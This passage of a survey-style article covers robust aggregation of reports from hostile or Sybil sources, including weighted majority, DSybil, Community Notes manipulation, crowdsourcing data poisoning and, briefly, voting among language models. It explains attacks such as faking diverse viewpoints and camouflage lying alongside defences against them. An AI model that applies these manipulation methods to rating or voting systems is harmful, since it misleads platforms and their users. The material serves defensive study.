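| Exactly one, chosen at random, every time | 0% |
| Each one independently, a third of the time | 25.9% |
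| All three together, a third of the time | 33.3% |
| Exactly two, chosen at random, half the time | 50% |

The last pattern does the most damage because two hostile sources are enough to win, so controlling a third would be a waste.

### Three accounts with one controller

Suppose three accounts share a controller, so they are either all honest, with probability 0.8, or all hostile. A fourth source is honest with probability 0.9, independently of the other three. As in Wang and colleagues' model, honest sources never err. Only four realisations are possible:

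| Honest sources | Probability |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.72 |
| Only the fourth | 0.18 |
| Only the three linked accounts | 0.08 |
| None | 0.02 |

A decision maker who doesn't know about the link gives each of the three accounts a weight of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 and the fourth source a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197. The linked accounts have a combined weight of 4.159, so they win whenever they agree, and the decision can be wrong 20% of the time. Always following the fourth source would limit the error to 10%. By treating the four sources as independent, the decision maker would also wrongly calculate that the error is at most 5.6%.

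The remedy is to give the linked accounts a combined weight of 1.386, so that the fourth source outweighs them. This also removes the advantage of opening more accounts. If each account is weighted separately, the controller needs only two to outweigh the fourth source.

### When does the most probable realisation still give the best rule?

Most Probable Realisation, which follows the most probable explanation of the reports, can use any set of probabilities, including those for dependent sources. In the example above, when the linked accounts disagree with the fourth source, it compares 0.08 with 0.18 and correctly follows the fourth.

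Wang and colleagues prove that the rule still has the lowest guaranteed error if adding honest sources to a realisation never makes it less probable. They also prove a more general condition. Divide the sources into any two sides, and ask two questions about each side:

1. How probable is the most probable realisation made up only of sources on this side?
2. How probable is it that the honest sources are exactly the sources on this side?

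The rule uses the first question to choose between the sides, but its guarantee depends on the second. The rule is optimal if the side that does at least as well on the first question always does at least as well on the second. The linked-accounts example meets this condition.

The rule can fail when the two questions favour different sides. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample with three sources, and the probabilities below reproduce its results.

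| Honest sources | Probability | Most Probable Realisation | Always following source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.4 | Safe | Safe |
| Only 1 | 0.3 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Only 3 | 0.2 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 1 and 2 | 0.1 | Safe | Unsafe |
| Guaranteed accuracy | | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Suppose sources 1 and 2 report A and source 3 reports B. The most probable explanation is that only source 1 is honest, so the rule picks A. But if only source 1 is honest, source 2 is hostile and can join source 3 in reporting B, and the rule then picks B. Siding with sources 1 and 2 therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer in the 0.3 case. It does so only in the 0.1 case, and it gives the wrong answer in the 0.2 case, where only source 3 is honest and the other two agree against it.

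### Why is the best rule hard to find?

The realisations under which a rule is safe must all overlap, so finding the best rule means finding the most probable collection of overlapping realisations. Wang and colleagues prove that finding this collection is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

Their proof uses the clique problem, a standard hard problem about networks of points joined by lines. A *clique* is a group of points in which every two are joined. The proof turns any network into a decision problem:

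1. Each line becomes a source.
2. Each point becomes a realisation, in which the honest sources are the lines that touch that point.
3. All these realisations are equally probable.

Two realisations share a source exactly when a line joins their points, so a set of realisations in which every pair shares a source is a clique. If the network has V points, a rule with guaranteed accuracy of at least k/V exists exactly when the network has a clique of k points. For example, a triangle with a fourth point joined to one of its corners gives four sources and four realisations, each realisation with probability 1/4. The largest clique is the triangle, so the best guaranteed accuracy is 75%. An efficient way to find the best rule would also solve the clique problem efficiently.

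For a small panel, a computer can avoid the difficulty by comparing every collection of overlapping realisations that can't be extended. There are only 81 such collections with five sources, but about 230 billion with eight.

For larger groups, Wang and colleagues suggest approximate methods. The simplest is a greedy method that starts with the realisation in which everyone is honest, then repeatedly adds the most probable realisation that overlaps with all those chosen so far. It finds the best rule in the counterexample above, but in other cases an early choice can prevent it from doing so. Suppose the probability is 0.3 that only source 1 is honest, 0.25 that only source 2 is, 0.25 that only sources 2 and 3 are, and 0.2 that only sources 1 and 2 are. The greedy method first adds the realisation in which only source 1 is honest, so source 1 must also be honest in every realisation it adds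 later. It ends with a guaranteed accuracy of 50%, although following source 2 would guarantee 70%.

One variant avoids early commitments by adding a realisation only after every larger realisation that contains it. It can miss a very probable small realisation because it doesn't look ahead. Another variant scores each candidate by the average probability of all the realisations that choosing it would add. All three greedy methods find the best rule when adding honest sources never makes a realisation less probable.

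The other method, local search, improves a finished collection by adding a new realisation, removing those that don't overlap with it and adding their complements. In the example where the greedy method reaches 50%, adding the realisation that contains only source 2 raises the guarantee to 70% in one step.

Wang and colleagues tested these methods on groups of 3 to 11 sources with randomly generated probabilities for the realisations. Simple majority did clearly worst because it ignores those probabilities. Most Probable Realisation did somewhat worse than the greedy methods, and local search was generally best. The differences shrank as sources became more likely to be honest. When each source was honest only half the time, adding sources surprisingly made the results worse. The researchers suggest that methods can exploit random differences between realisations in a small group, and that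 this benefit fades as the group grows.

They conclude that Most Probable Realisation works reasonably well when malicious users are rare. The tests are weaker evidence about Sybil attacks, because there is no reason to expect randomly generated probabilities to resemble those produced by a few attackers who each control a block of accounts.

### When can a random choice do better?

Sometimes the decision maker has no reason to distinguish between sources, such as strangers who rate an app. The probability that a particular set of sources is the honest one then depends only on the size of the set. Simple majority isn't always the best rule in this case. Suppose three sources are all honest with probability 0.25, each pair is the honest pair with probability 0.10, and each source is the only honest one with probability 0.15. Simple majority guarantees 55% accuracy, while following any one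 source guarantees 60%. These figures match those in an example by Wang and colleagues.

For interchangeable sources, Wang and colleagues prove that at least one optimal deterministic rule has a simple form. For each group size below half the total, the rule is safe either under no realisations of that size or under the largest possible number that all overlap with one another. It can reach that maximum by trusting only groups that include one chosen source. The decision maker therefore only has to find the smallest group size worth trusting, which leaves about n/2 options to compare for n sources.

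A rule that sometimes chooses at random can do better still. Their example has 11 sources:

| Number of honest sources | Number of such realisations | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 330 | 0.001 | 0.33 |

The best deterministic rule is to trust any group of ten or more sources, and any group of four or more that includes source 1. Source 1 belongs to 120 of the 330 groups of four, so the guaranteed accuracy is 0.12 + 0.55 + 0.12 = 79%.

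The random rule picks with equal probability from the options that at least four sources support. If ten or eleven sources are honest, only the correct option has enough support. If four are honest, the seven hostile sources can give at most one wrong option enough support, so the rule is right at least half the time. Its guaranteed accuracy is 0.12 + 0.55 + 0.33/2 = 83.5%.

No rule can do better in this example. If two groups of four have no member in common, the same reports can arrive whichever group is honest. The rule's chances of being right in those two cases therefore add up to at most 1, so its average over all groups of four is at most one half. The same argument shows that a random choice can't improve the guarantee when honesty is independent, because weighted voting is already safe under the more probable realisation in every complementary pair.

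The decision maker should make the random choice only after the reports arrive. If there are several wrong options and the attackers know the random choice in advance, they can support a wrong option that the choice favours.

### How could a decision maker know which sources are linked?

Wang and colleagues leave this question to other work but suggest some starting points. One is a shared condition that affects all the sources at once. Suppose a platform is under attack 10% of the time. During an attack, each account is hostile with probability 0.5, and at other times with probability 0.02. Overall, an account is hostile 6.8% of the time, but if one account is hostile, the chance that another is too rises to 37%.

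For five such accounts, simple majority has a guaranteed error of 5.0%, but treating honesty as independent wrongly gives 0.3%. Simple majority is still the best rule despite this dependence, because larger honest groups remain more probable than smaller ones.

Another approach is to look for accounts that behave alike. Wang and colleagues describe a defence by Yuan and colleagues that groups crowdsourcing workers by similarity and then tests them with questions whose answers are known. Sybil workers may evade the tests by working together to recognise those questions. Similar answers are also weak evidence of a shared controller when sources are accurate, because two independent scanners with competence 0.95 agree 90.5% of the time on a question with two options.

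Evidence from outside the reports avoids this problem. *Exploiting Trust for Resilient Hypothesis Testing* (2024) describes robots that send measurements to a central computer, which also receives separate, imperfect observations of how trustworthy each robot is. Its two-stage method first estimates which robots are legitimate, and works even when malicious robots outnumber the others.

### Limiting the influence of new accounts

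A decision maker who can't identify linked accounts can still limit the harm that each new one does. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) summarises the Influence Limiter, which tracks how much each rater has improved or worsened the predictions for a given user, as judged by that user's own later ratings. It then limits the rater's influence on the next item so that the new rating can do no more damage than the good the rater has done so far, plus a small allowance of c/n.

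An attacker with n accounts can therefore do at most c of net damage across all items. If c is 1 and n is 1,000, each new account starts with an allowance of 0.001. The limits apply to honest newcomers too, so the system wastes some of their information. Resnick and Sami prove that the amount lost per honest rater grows in proportion to log(n/c), and that no method with the same guarantee can avoid this in the worst case.

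The logarithm comes from the number of questions it takes to tell knowledge from luck. Among 1,000 accounts that guess on yes-or-no questions, about one will get the first ten right. With twice as many accounts, it takes about one more question to narrow the lucky guessers down to one. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, no finite record is long enough, so a fully robust system would have to ignore honest raters entirely.

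The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of a rating. An attacker might also use one rating to distort predictions made after more ratings arrive, and Resnick and Sami say this threat is more serious for recommender systems than for prediction markets.

DSybil, by Yu and colleagues, recommends items such as news stories and learns whether each user liked them. Every account starts with zero trust. If the supporters of an item have enough trust between them, DSybil can recommend it. If no item has enough, it picks one at random, and the result changes the supporters' trust:

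- If the user likes an item picked at random, its supporters' trust doubles. Supporters with no trust first share a fixed amount between them.
- If the user dislikes an item, its supporters lose half their trust, however DSybil chose it.
- If the user likes an item whose supporters already had enough trust, nobody gains any.

Because the amount is fixed, a million new accounts together get no more starting trust from one item than ten would. The last rule stops attackers from gaining trust by voting for items that were already going to win, but it also denies trust to honest users who vote for those items.

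Yu and colleagues prove that the expected number of bad recommendations grows at most in proportion to D·log M, where M is the largest number of Sybil accounts that vote on any item and D is the number of like-minded honest users needed to cover a large share of the good items. Raising M from 100,000 to 10 billion only about doubles the bound.

A test of DSybil used a year of data from Digg, a news site where users vote for stories. With 10 billion Sybil votes on each story and an average of 1,239 honest ones, about 12% of the recommendations were bad. This fell to 6% if the user had been using DSybil for a day before the attack, and to 4% after a month. To keep Sybil votes within 10 billion per story, DSybil makes each voting account solve a one-minute computing puzzle every week once an item has very many votes. An attacker would need about a million computers to cast that many.

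Both methods need a user who makes many choices and finds out afterwards which were good. They can't protect a single decision about an app if nobody has a track record. They also let accounts earn more influence, which gives attackers a reason to build it up before they attack.

### Fake agreement on Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, tries to discount support from people who think alike. Users write notes about misleading posts and rate one another's notes. The system models each rating as

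average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

If only people with one viewpoint like a note, the last term accounts for their ratings and the note's helpfulness score stays low. X normally displays a note only if this score exceeds 0.40. This is similar to giving linked accounts a single weight, but the system infers viewpoints from past ratings, which an attacker can choose.

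*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Stanford and the Community Notes team, shows how an attacker can fake broad agreement. The attacker's accounts first rate existing notes to appear to hold different viewpoints, then all rate the target note as helpful. In simulations, 100 accounts covered most of the range of viewpoints after rating 100 notes each.

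The researchers then estimated how many extra ratings would push real notes over the threshold. Fewer than ten would be enough for up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores if attackers could reach the most extreme viewpoints, or up to 7.0% if they could reach only the range that the simulated accounts did. Fewer than ten would not be enough for any note that scored low enough to count as unhelpful.

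An account can sometimes raise a note's score by rating it unhelpful. Scoring a note amounts to drawing a line through its ratings, arranged by the raters' viewpoints, and reading the line's height at the neutral point. If all the existing raters are on one side of that point and like the note, a low rating from someone even further out on the same side tilts the line and raises its height at the neutral point. In weighted majority voting with positive weights, a vote against an option can't raise that option's score.

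Selvam and colleagues estimate that ten accounts would cost about $30, almost all of it for phone plans to verify them. Their main defence is to stop attackers from choosing which notes they rate. X now calculates a second score from ratings it requests from contributors, and withholds a note if the two scores differ too much. In their cost model, if X sampled 1% of accounts, an attacker would need a hundred times as many fake accounts, which would cost about $3,000. X also looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes, which makes it harder to reuse the ten accounts.

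Attackers can also suppress good notes. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. The algorithm filters out raters who often disagree with its decisions. This worked well when hostile raters were rare but failed once they made up about 12% of raters, because they had shifted the decisions used to judge them. At that point, none of the helpful notes appeared, even though the hostile raters were not coordinating.

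Coordinated raters who targeted notes with one political leaning had to make up about 20% of raters to suppress all the helpful notes with that leaning, and notes with the other leaning were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by political leaning, as few as 5% could suppress nine in ten of the targeted notes. These simulations test an open system in which hostile accounts rate as freely as honest ones, so they don't measure how much the newer defence helps. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) points out that nobody has formally described what this kind of ranking guarantees, so researchers have to find its weaknesses by experiment.

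### Drawing sources at random

Random selection makes it harder for attackers to concentrate on one decision. *Accord* (Schuh, 2026) applies it to a system that settles disputes over digital contracts. Jurors deposit money as a stake, and the system draws them at random in proportion to their stakes. Each juror drawn has one vote. A jury starts with 3 members, and successive appeals raise the number to 7, 15 and then 31.

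The table uses Schuh's formula to calculate the chance that an attacker controls most of a jury, treating each draw as independent.

| Attacker's share of all stakes | 3 jurors | 7 jurors | 31 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.6% | 7.1% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 29.0% | 12.8% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 71.0% | 87.2% |

Appeals protect against an attacker who holds less than half the stakes but help one who holds more. Schuh contrasts this design with UMA, which has no random juries and weights each person's vote by the tokens they hold. In March 2025, someone with about 25% of UMA's voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million betting market.

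Accord gives each account at most one seat on a jury, so an attacker who wants several seats has to split the stake among several accounts. A court can make this harder by requiring every account to hold a credential, such as proof of a professional qualification. An attacker who wants 16 seats then needs at least 16 credentials, so the protection depends on how carefully the issuer checks applicants.

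Organisers of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public discuss policy, face a related problem. They select members from volunteers but set quotas for characteristics such as age and education, so a volunteer can improve their chances by lying about these characteristics. Suppose 10 of 100 volunteers belong to a group with 5 reserved seats, while the other 90 compete for 15 seats. If one of the 90 falsely claims to belong to the group, their chance of selection rises from 17% to 45%.

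In *Maximally Random Sortition*, De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) propose choosing with equal probability among all panels that meet the quotas. Some widely used methods choose from only a few possible panels, so one volunteer's selection can be strongly correlated with another's. A less predictable draw makes it harder to know whom to bribe. Their algorithm could make this choice in 78 of 86 real selection problems, and they prove that its resistance to false claims is close to the best possible for large pools. According to practitioners' anecdotes in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), people who lie about their characteristics usually act alone, although organised groups may become more common if assemblies gain political importance.

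## Can an attacker earn a high weight before lying?

Yes, and it can take very few reports. If a decision maker estimates competence as (correct + 1)/(total + 2), an account outweighs a user after two true reports. After 18 true reports out of 18, its estimated competence is 19/20, or 0.95, and its weight is ln 19, equal to that of the panel's scanner. Telling the truth for a time to gain weight for a later lie is called *camouflage*.

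An honest source may fail to match that record. A scanner with competence 0.95 has only a 40% chance of getting all 18 answers right, while an attacker who knows the answers can do it every time.

When a camouflaged account with weight ln 19 joins the five-source panel and then lies, the panel's error rises from 4.6% to 25.5% if a coin toss settles ties. Two such accounts raise it to 77.2%. Three always win, so an attacker can take complete control of a decision with 54 true reports.

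A single lie lowers the account's weight only from 2.94 to 2.25, and 19 more true reports restore it. An attacker can therefore lie once in every twenty reports and keep the account's weight close to the scanner's indefinitely.

Allowing for a chance of hostility helps only partly. If that chance is 10%, an account with 18 true reports has an adjusted weight of 1.77 and still outweighs two of the panel's users. Those reports are no reason to lower the 10%, because a hostile account would have told the truth on those questions too.

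### Cutting weights after mistakes

A decision maker who learns the right answer after each decision can punish lies as they happen. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, describe a simple way to do this:

1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. Choose the option with more total weight.
3. If that option turns out to be wrong, multiply the weight of every source that supported it by a fixed factor between 0 and 1, such as 1/2.

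The proof that this works follows the total weight. When the algorithm makes a mistake, the wrong sources hold at least half the total. Halving their weights removes at least a quarter of it, so after M mistakes, n sources have a total weight of at most n(3/4)^M. If the best source has made m mistakes, its own weight is still at least (1/2)^m, which can't exceed the total. Therefore

(1/2)^m ≤ n(3/4)^M, which gives M ≤ (m + log₂ n)/log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41(m + log₂ n).

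With ten sources, the best of which errs five times, the algorithm makes at most 20 mistakes, however many decisions it makes. Because the proof uses no probabilities, this limit holds whatever the other nine sources do, even if they know the rule, coordinate their reports and choose when to lie.

Telling the truth before lying is less effective here because true reports never raise a weight above its starting value. Suppose nine hostile sources face one source that is always right. If all nine lie together, their combined weight falls from 9 to 4.5, 2.25, 1.125 and then 0.56, so the honest source outweighs them after four mistakes. If they take turns, so that each lie has only slightly more than half the total weight behind it, they can cause five mistakes, compared with the eight that the bound allows.

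Waiting can still help an attacker if honest sources make mistakes in the meantime. The bound also holds if the algorithm cuts the weights of wrong sources after every decision, even when its decision was right. Suppose the panel uses this version, and each of the four users has made 60 more mistakes than the scanner. An attacker who then captures the scanner can cause at least 58 wrong decisions before the users can outvote it, even if they are always right from then on.

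Littlestone and Warmuth's variant for changing conditions reduces this advantage. It stops cutting a source's weight once that weight falls below a set share of the total. With five sources and a 5% threshold, a captured scanner can cause at most four mistakes before four users who are always right outvote it. The bound for this variant is the sum, over all periods, of the best source's mistakes in that period plus a term proportional to log n.

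### What the mistake bound leaves out

The bound is only useful if at least one source is reliable throughout. Over 1,000 decisions, an honest scanner with competence 0.95 makes about 50 mistakes, and the bound for the panel is 126. If the scanner is hostile and the best user makes 300 mistakes, the bound is 728, which is more than the 500 mistakes expected from tossing a coin.

A milder penalty improves the bound over a long run. When the algorithm multiplies a wrong source's weight by 0.9 instead of 0.5, each mistake by the best source adds 2.05 mistakes to the bound rather than 2.41. But with ten sources, the fixed part of the bound rises from 8 mistakes to 45, because bad sources lose weight more slowly.

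The bound also counts every mistake equally. An attacker who can cause only four wrong decisions may be satisfied if one of them lets a profitable piece of malware into the store, and loses little by telling the truth about everything else.

Finally, the decision maker has to find out the right answer. An app store that rejects an app may never learn that it was clean. If the answers arrive a month late, a source can lie for a month before losing any weight.

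### A malicious expert who adapts

Researchers have also studied what one hostile source can do to a forecaster that uses this kind of update. In the basic model, an honest expert is right with probability p each time, and a malicious expert always knows the correct answer. The two start with equal weight. The forecaster takes a weighted average of their predictions, and its loss is the share of weight on the wrong option. This loss equals the chance of error if the forecaster instead follows one expert, picked at random with probability proportional to weight.

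Truong and Kiyavash (2013) introduced this problem in *Optimal adversarial strategies in learning with expert advice*. They proved that the malicious expert should always lie under logarithmic loss, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Always lying was also best in their experiments with squared error. Under the loss described above, their experiments suggested a threshold strategy, in which the expert decides whether to lie based on its weight.

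*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System With a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2021) first considers an attacker who must decide in advance when to lie and when to tell the truth. It proves that constant lying is close to the best such plan over a long run. Even so, constant lying does little harm. If each wrong prediction halves an expert's weight, a constant liar adds only about 1.3 wrong decisions to those the honest expert would have caused, however long the run.

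Telling the truth to gain weight doesn't help an attacker with a fixed plan much, because true reports can also reduce the forecaster's error. When the honest expert is wrong, a lie makes the forecaster completely wrong, while a true report partly corrects the forecast. Etesami and colleagues improve slightly on constant lying with a plan that mixes lies and truths in the first half, then lies throughout the second. If the honest expert is right 80% of the time, the first half repeats one lie followed by four truths. In simulations, this plan did more damage than constant lying over long runs. It also came close to the best fixed plan for runs of 10 to 26 decisions, and matched it in some of them.

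An attacker who can watch the weights change does better than one who follows a fixed plan. Etesami and colleagues show how to calculate the best adaptive strategy by working backwards from the last decision. The calculation stays manageable because the weights depend only on how many penalties each expert has received, not on the order of the penalties. In the simulations, the adaptive attacker's advantage over fixed plans grew with the number of decisions.

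Another simulation had one malicious expert and four honest ones. When the honest experts all had an accuracy of 0.5, the damage was almost the same as against a single honest expert with their combined weight. The two cases differed more when the honest experts' accuracies ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A malicious expert who knows nothing about the correct answers can't do better than report at random.

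*Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) analyses a simple adaptive strategy. The malicious expert lies when its weight equals the honest expert's. If the honest expert is right, the malicious expert's share of the total weight falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The malicious expert then tells the truth until the honest one makes a mistake, which makes the weights equal again.

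When the honest expert is right 80% of the time, this strategy raises the forecaster's long-run loss from 20% to 22.7%. The malicious expert also tells the truth 80% of the time, so the two have equally good records. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that if the honest expert is right with probability p, the best adaptive attack always keeps the loss above 1 − p but can't raise it above 1 − p², which is 36% here.

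A new calculation shows that, with equal starting weights and a penalty of one half, an adaptive attacker can achieve at most 22.7% in the long run. To lie repeatedly at a given weight, the attacker must regain that weight after each lie by telling the truth when the honest expert errs. The attacker gains the most from this when the weights are close to equal.

The next table compares attacks over 1,000 decisions. Its last row covers a forecaster that follows whichever expert has more weight and breaks ties in a fixed order.

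| Forecaster | Malicious expert | Expected wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Averages the experts | Always lies | 201 |
| Averages the experts | Adapts | 227 |
| Follows the heavier expert | Adapts | 360 |

These results are consistent with Littlestone and Warmuth's bound, which limits the forecaster's mistakes to a constant multiple of the best source's. The honest expert makes about 200 mistakes, so the bound is 484, and the malicious expert causes extra mistakes without pushing the total past it. Littlestone and Warmuth also show that a forecaster can bring the multiple as close to 1 as desired by choosing an expert at random in proportion to weight and using a milder penalty.

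The damage depends on the size of the penalty. The adaptive attack above raises the loss to 26.5% if each mistake multiplies a weight by 0.1, but to only 20.4% if the factor is 0.9. A harsh penalty also cuts the honest expert's weight after each mistake, which gives the attacker a larger share of the total weight for its next lie.

Bayraktar and colleagues therefore make the penalty milder over time. Their penalty factor rises from about 0.79 at the 100th decision to 0.98 at the 10,000th. They prove that the average loss then approaches 1 − p, the honest expert's error rate, whatever the attacker does. Over 100,000 decisions, their bound allows about 370 more wrong decisions than the honest expert makes, compared with about 2,700 for the adaptive attack on a fixed penalty of one half. But a milder penalty also lets a long-trusted source lie many times before it loses much influence.

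### Weights based on agreement

Many crowdsourcing platforms never learn the right answers, so they estimate workers' reliability from how well they agree with one another. The best-known method is the Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, explain the version with two options. Each worker has one probability of being right when the true label is 1 and another when it is 0. The platform alternates between two steps until the results settle:

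1. Use the current estimates of reliability to calculate how probable each label is.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate each worker's reliability again.

A worker who always contradicts the others soon has little influence. But the method scores workers by how well they match its own answers, so an attacker who changes one of those answers also improves the hostile workers' records.

Suppose five honest workers with competence 0.7 label each item, and the platform starts with a simple majority. Two hostile accounts see the honest labels before voting. They vote for the wrong option whenever they can make it win, and otherwise side with the majority. The error rises from 16.3% with the honest workers alone to 47.2%. The hostile accounts agree with the platform's answer every time, while each honest worker agrees with it only 68% of the time. If the platform then sets weights from these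 agreement rates, the hostile accounts gain more influence.

Miao and colleagues turn this idea into an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses the hostile workers' labels to maximise the number of answers changed, plus a term that increases with how reliable those workers appear. In the resulting strategy, the hostile workers agree with honest workers on items where the answer is hard to change and lie on items where it is easier. To assess the worst case, Miao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the aggregation method and all the honest labels.

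*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) studies the same weakness when workers report numbers. It tests attacks on two *truth discovery* methods, which estimate the correct values and the workers' weights together. One of them, CRH, starts with equal weights and takes a weighted average of the reports for each item. It then gives more weight to workers whose reports were close to those averages, and repeats both steps.

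One of their datasets has 38 workers who rate the emotion in 700 short texts from −100 to 100, with ten ratings for each text. The researchers added four hostile workers, about 10% of the new total, and each targeted text received only one extra rating. Hostile ratings had to stay within the range of the honest ones. Against CRH, the average squared change in the targeted texts' scores was 93.69, equivalent to a shift of about 10 points on the 200-point scale.

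The attack did more damage than giving random ratings or always giving the highest possible rating. The attacker gave up on some targets that were hard to change, which made the hostile workers look more reliable and increased their influence on the other targets. When 20% of the workers were hostile, they had higher weights than the honest workers. An attacker who saw only some of the honest ratings did less damage, but usually still more than the two simpler attacks.

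Fang and colleagues tested two defences. The first sorts the reports on each item by value, divides them into groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages. The second removes the workers whose absence would change the results most. The second worked better, but it requires the platform to know how many workers are hostile. Both reduced the damage but could still fail when many workers were hostile. With 30% hostile workers in a dataset of temperature forecasts, the first defence still allowed an average squared change of 14.57, which corresponds to about four degrees.

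Later attacks need less information. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* describes an attack that does not require knowing how the platform combines labels, and that also chooses which items the hostile workers should label. Selvam and colleagues' attack on Community Notes also relies on camouflage. Requesting labels or ratings at random defends against both attacks, because it stops hostile accounts from choosing where to build a record and where to use it.

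### Filtering out suspicious sources

A platform can remove a suspicious worker instead of lowering the worker's weight. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) gives workers penalties for disagreements. If nine workers choose one label and one chooses the other, the lone worker gets a penalty of 1 and the others get 1/9 each. A worker's score is the average penalty over the tasks they labelled.

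They tested this method and a second one, described below, on five real datasets with six ways of combining labels. Removing up to ten workers improved accuracy by 9.8% on average. The gain shows that some workers didn't fit the usual models, but it doesn't show that they were deliberate attackers. The paper also cites evidence of workers who label the first few tasks accurately and then answer at random, which looks like camouflage even if they only want to save effort.

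Coordinated attackers can defeat the averaged penalties. If five of them target a task that only three honest workers have labelled, each attacker gets a penalty of 1/5 and each honest worker gets 1/3. The second method gives the whole penalty for each label to one of the workers who chose it. It spreads these penalties as evenly as possible across tasks, then adds up each worker's penalties instead of averaging them, so a small group that attacks many tasks can't avoid a high total. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that this limits the damage from attackers who see all the honest labels, if each honest worker is either perfectly reliable or guessing.

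No filter can remove the threat completely, because k attackers can provably make themselves indistinguishable from k perfectly reliable workers by behaving as those workers would if some of the true labels were reversed. For some tasks, the platform then can't do better than guess. Filters based on disagreement can also penalize honest sources, as happened in the Community Notes simulations by Truong, Wu and colleagues.

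A platform should be especially wary of discounting a report because it disagrees with the majority on the same decision. The vote already counts that disagreement once, as weight on the other side. Suppose the panel cuts dissenters' weights by a third. When the scanner and one user oppose the other three users, their combined weight falls from 3.79 to 2.53, just below the three users' 2.54. The rule then decides every split as simple majority would, and its error rises from 4.6% to 9.7% even though nobody is hostile. Disagreement over many past decisions is better evidence, but only if most of the other sources were honest and didn't copy one another.

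### Estimating reliability from pairs

Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018), in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, compare workers with one another instead of with a majority. If two workers err independently and their competences p and q are the same for every task, the probability a that they agree satisfies

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The panel's scanner agrees with each user 68% of the time, and two users agree with each other 58% of the time. The left-hand side is therefore 0.36 for the scanner and a user, and 0.16 for two users. Multiplying 0.36 by 0.36, dividing by 0.16 and taking the square root gives 0.9, which is 2p − 1 for the scanner. The decision maker can therefore calculate that the scanner's competence is 0.95 without knowing any correct answers.

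This equation fails if hostile workers lie about the same tasks. Kleindessner and Awasthi add an unknown term for the correlation between each pair of workers' errors, and prove that the competences can still be found if at least n/2 + 2 of the n workers fit the simple model and are better than chance. Their proof therefore allows up to 48 hostile workers in a group of 100, and none in a group of five.

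Having half the workers fit the model isn't enough to identify the accurate ones. In one constructed case, either half could be the accurate, independent workers, with the other half less accurate and correlated, and both explanations fit the agreement rates equally well. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) claims that its approach can in principle tolerate far more than half the workers being hostile, if attackers don't see the honest responses. Even then, a hostile majority could imitate independent honest workers who believe the opposite answers, so the claim must depend on ruling out that kind of attack.

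The method needs a lot of data to guarantee precise estimates. If the agreement rates are wrong by at most β, Kleindessner and Awasthi's bound on the error in each competence is proportional to β^(1/4). Halving that bound takes about 256 times as many shared tasks. But in their experiments on synthetic and real data, the method clearly outperformed existing ones when hostile workers were present. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) addresses a similar problem by filtering out extreme values while reconstructing a matrix with corrupted entries.

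Comparing pairs exposes a group of liars better than a single liar. Two accounts that lie about the same 5% of apps make correlated errors, so the method can identify them and give them no weight. If only one account lies about 5% of apps, its errors are uncorrelated with those of honest workers whose error rates are constant, so the method can't distinguish it from a scanner with competence 0.95.

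### Hidden test questions

A platform can also mix in questions whose answers it already knows. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) points out that these *gold sets* don't suit open-ended tasks such as translation, which can have several good answers. They may also fail when participants collude, as students might when grading one another's work. Jagabathula and colleagues add that enough known answers can be hard and expensive to get.

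Test questions work best against attackers who lie often and can't recognise a test. If a random tenth of the questions are tests, an account that lies seven times has a 52% chance of lying on at least one of them, compared with 10% for an account that lies once. The platform also can't conclude much from one wrong answer, because an honest user with competence 0.7 fails three tests in ten.

An attacker with a specific target can avoid the risk altogether. A malware developer knows that the app store can't yet be using their new app as a test question. The developer's accounts can answer every other question truthfully, build up a perfect record and lie only about that app.

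## How does reliability weighting perform when language models vote and some are hostile?

Asking several language models the same question costs little, and their answers often differ. If the models choose from a fixed list of options, a program can settle the disagreement by counting votes, without extra training or any need to judge the models' reasoning. *Beyond Majority Voting* points out that many systems in which models work together still end with a simple majority vote.

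When no model is hostile, log-odds weights improve only slightly on simple majority voting. *Beyond Majority Voting* combined four models from different developers on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Simple majority voting was right 89.3% of the time. Weighted voting, with competences estimated from how the models' answers agreed, was right 90.4% of the time. The best model scored 91.0% alone, so someone who already knew which model was best would have done better using it alone. The gain from weighting was small partly because all four models gave the same answer to 69% of the questions, and a weighted vote can't change a unanimous answer.

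Adding four weaker models lowered the weighted vote's accuracy to 88.6%. If errors are independent and the weights are correct, extra models can't reduce accuracy, so either the models shared mistakes or the estimated weights were wrong.

### Three models, one or two of them hostile

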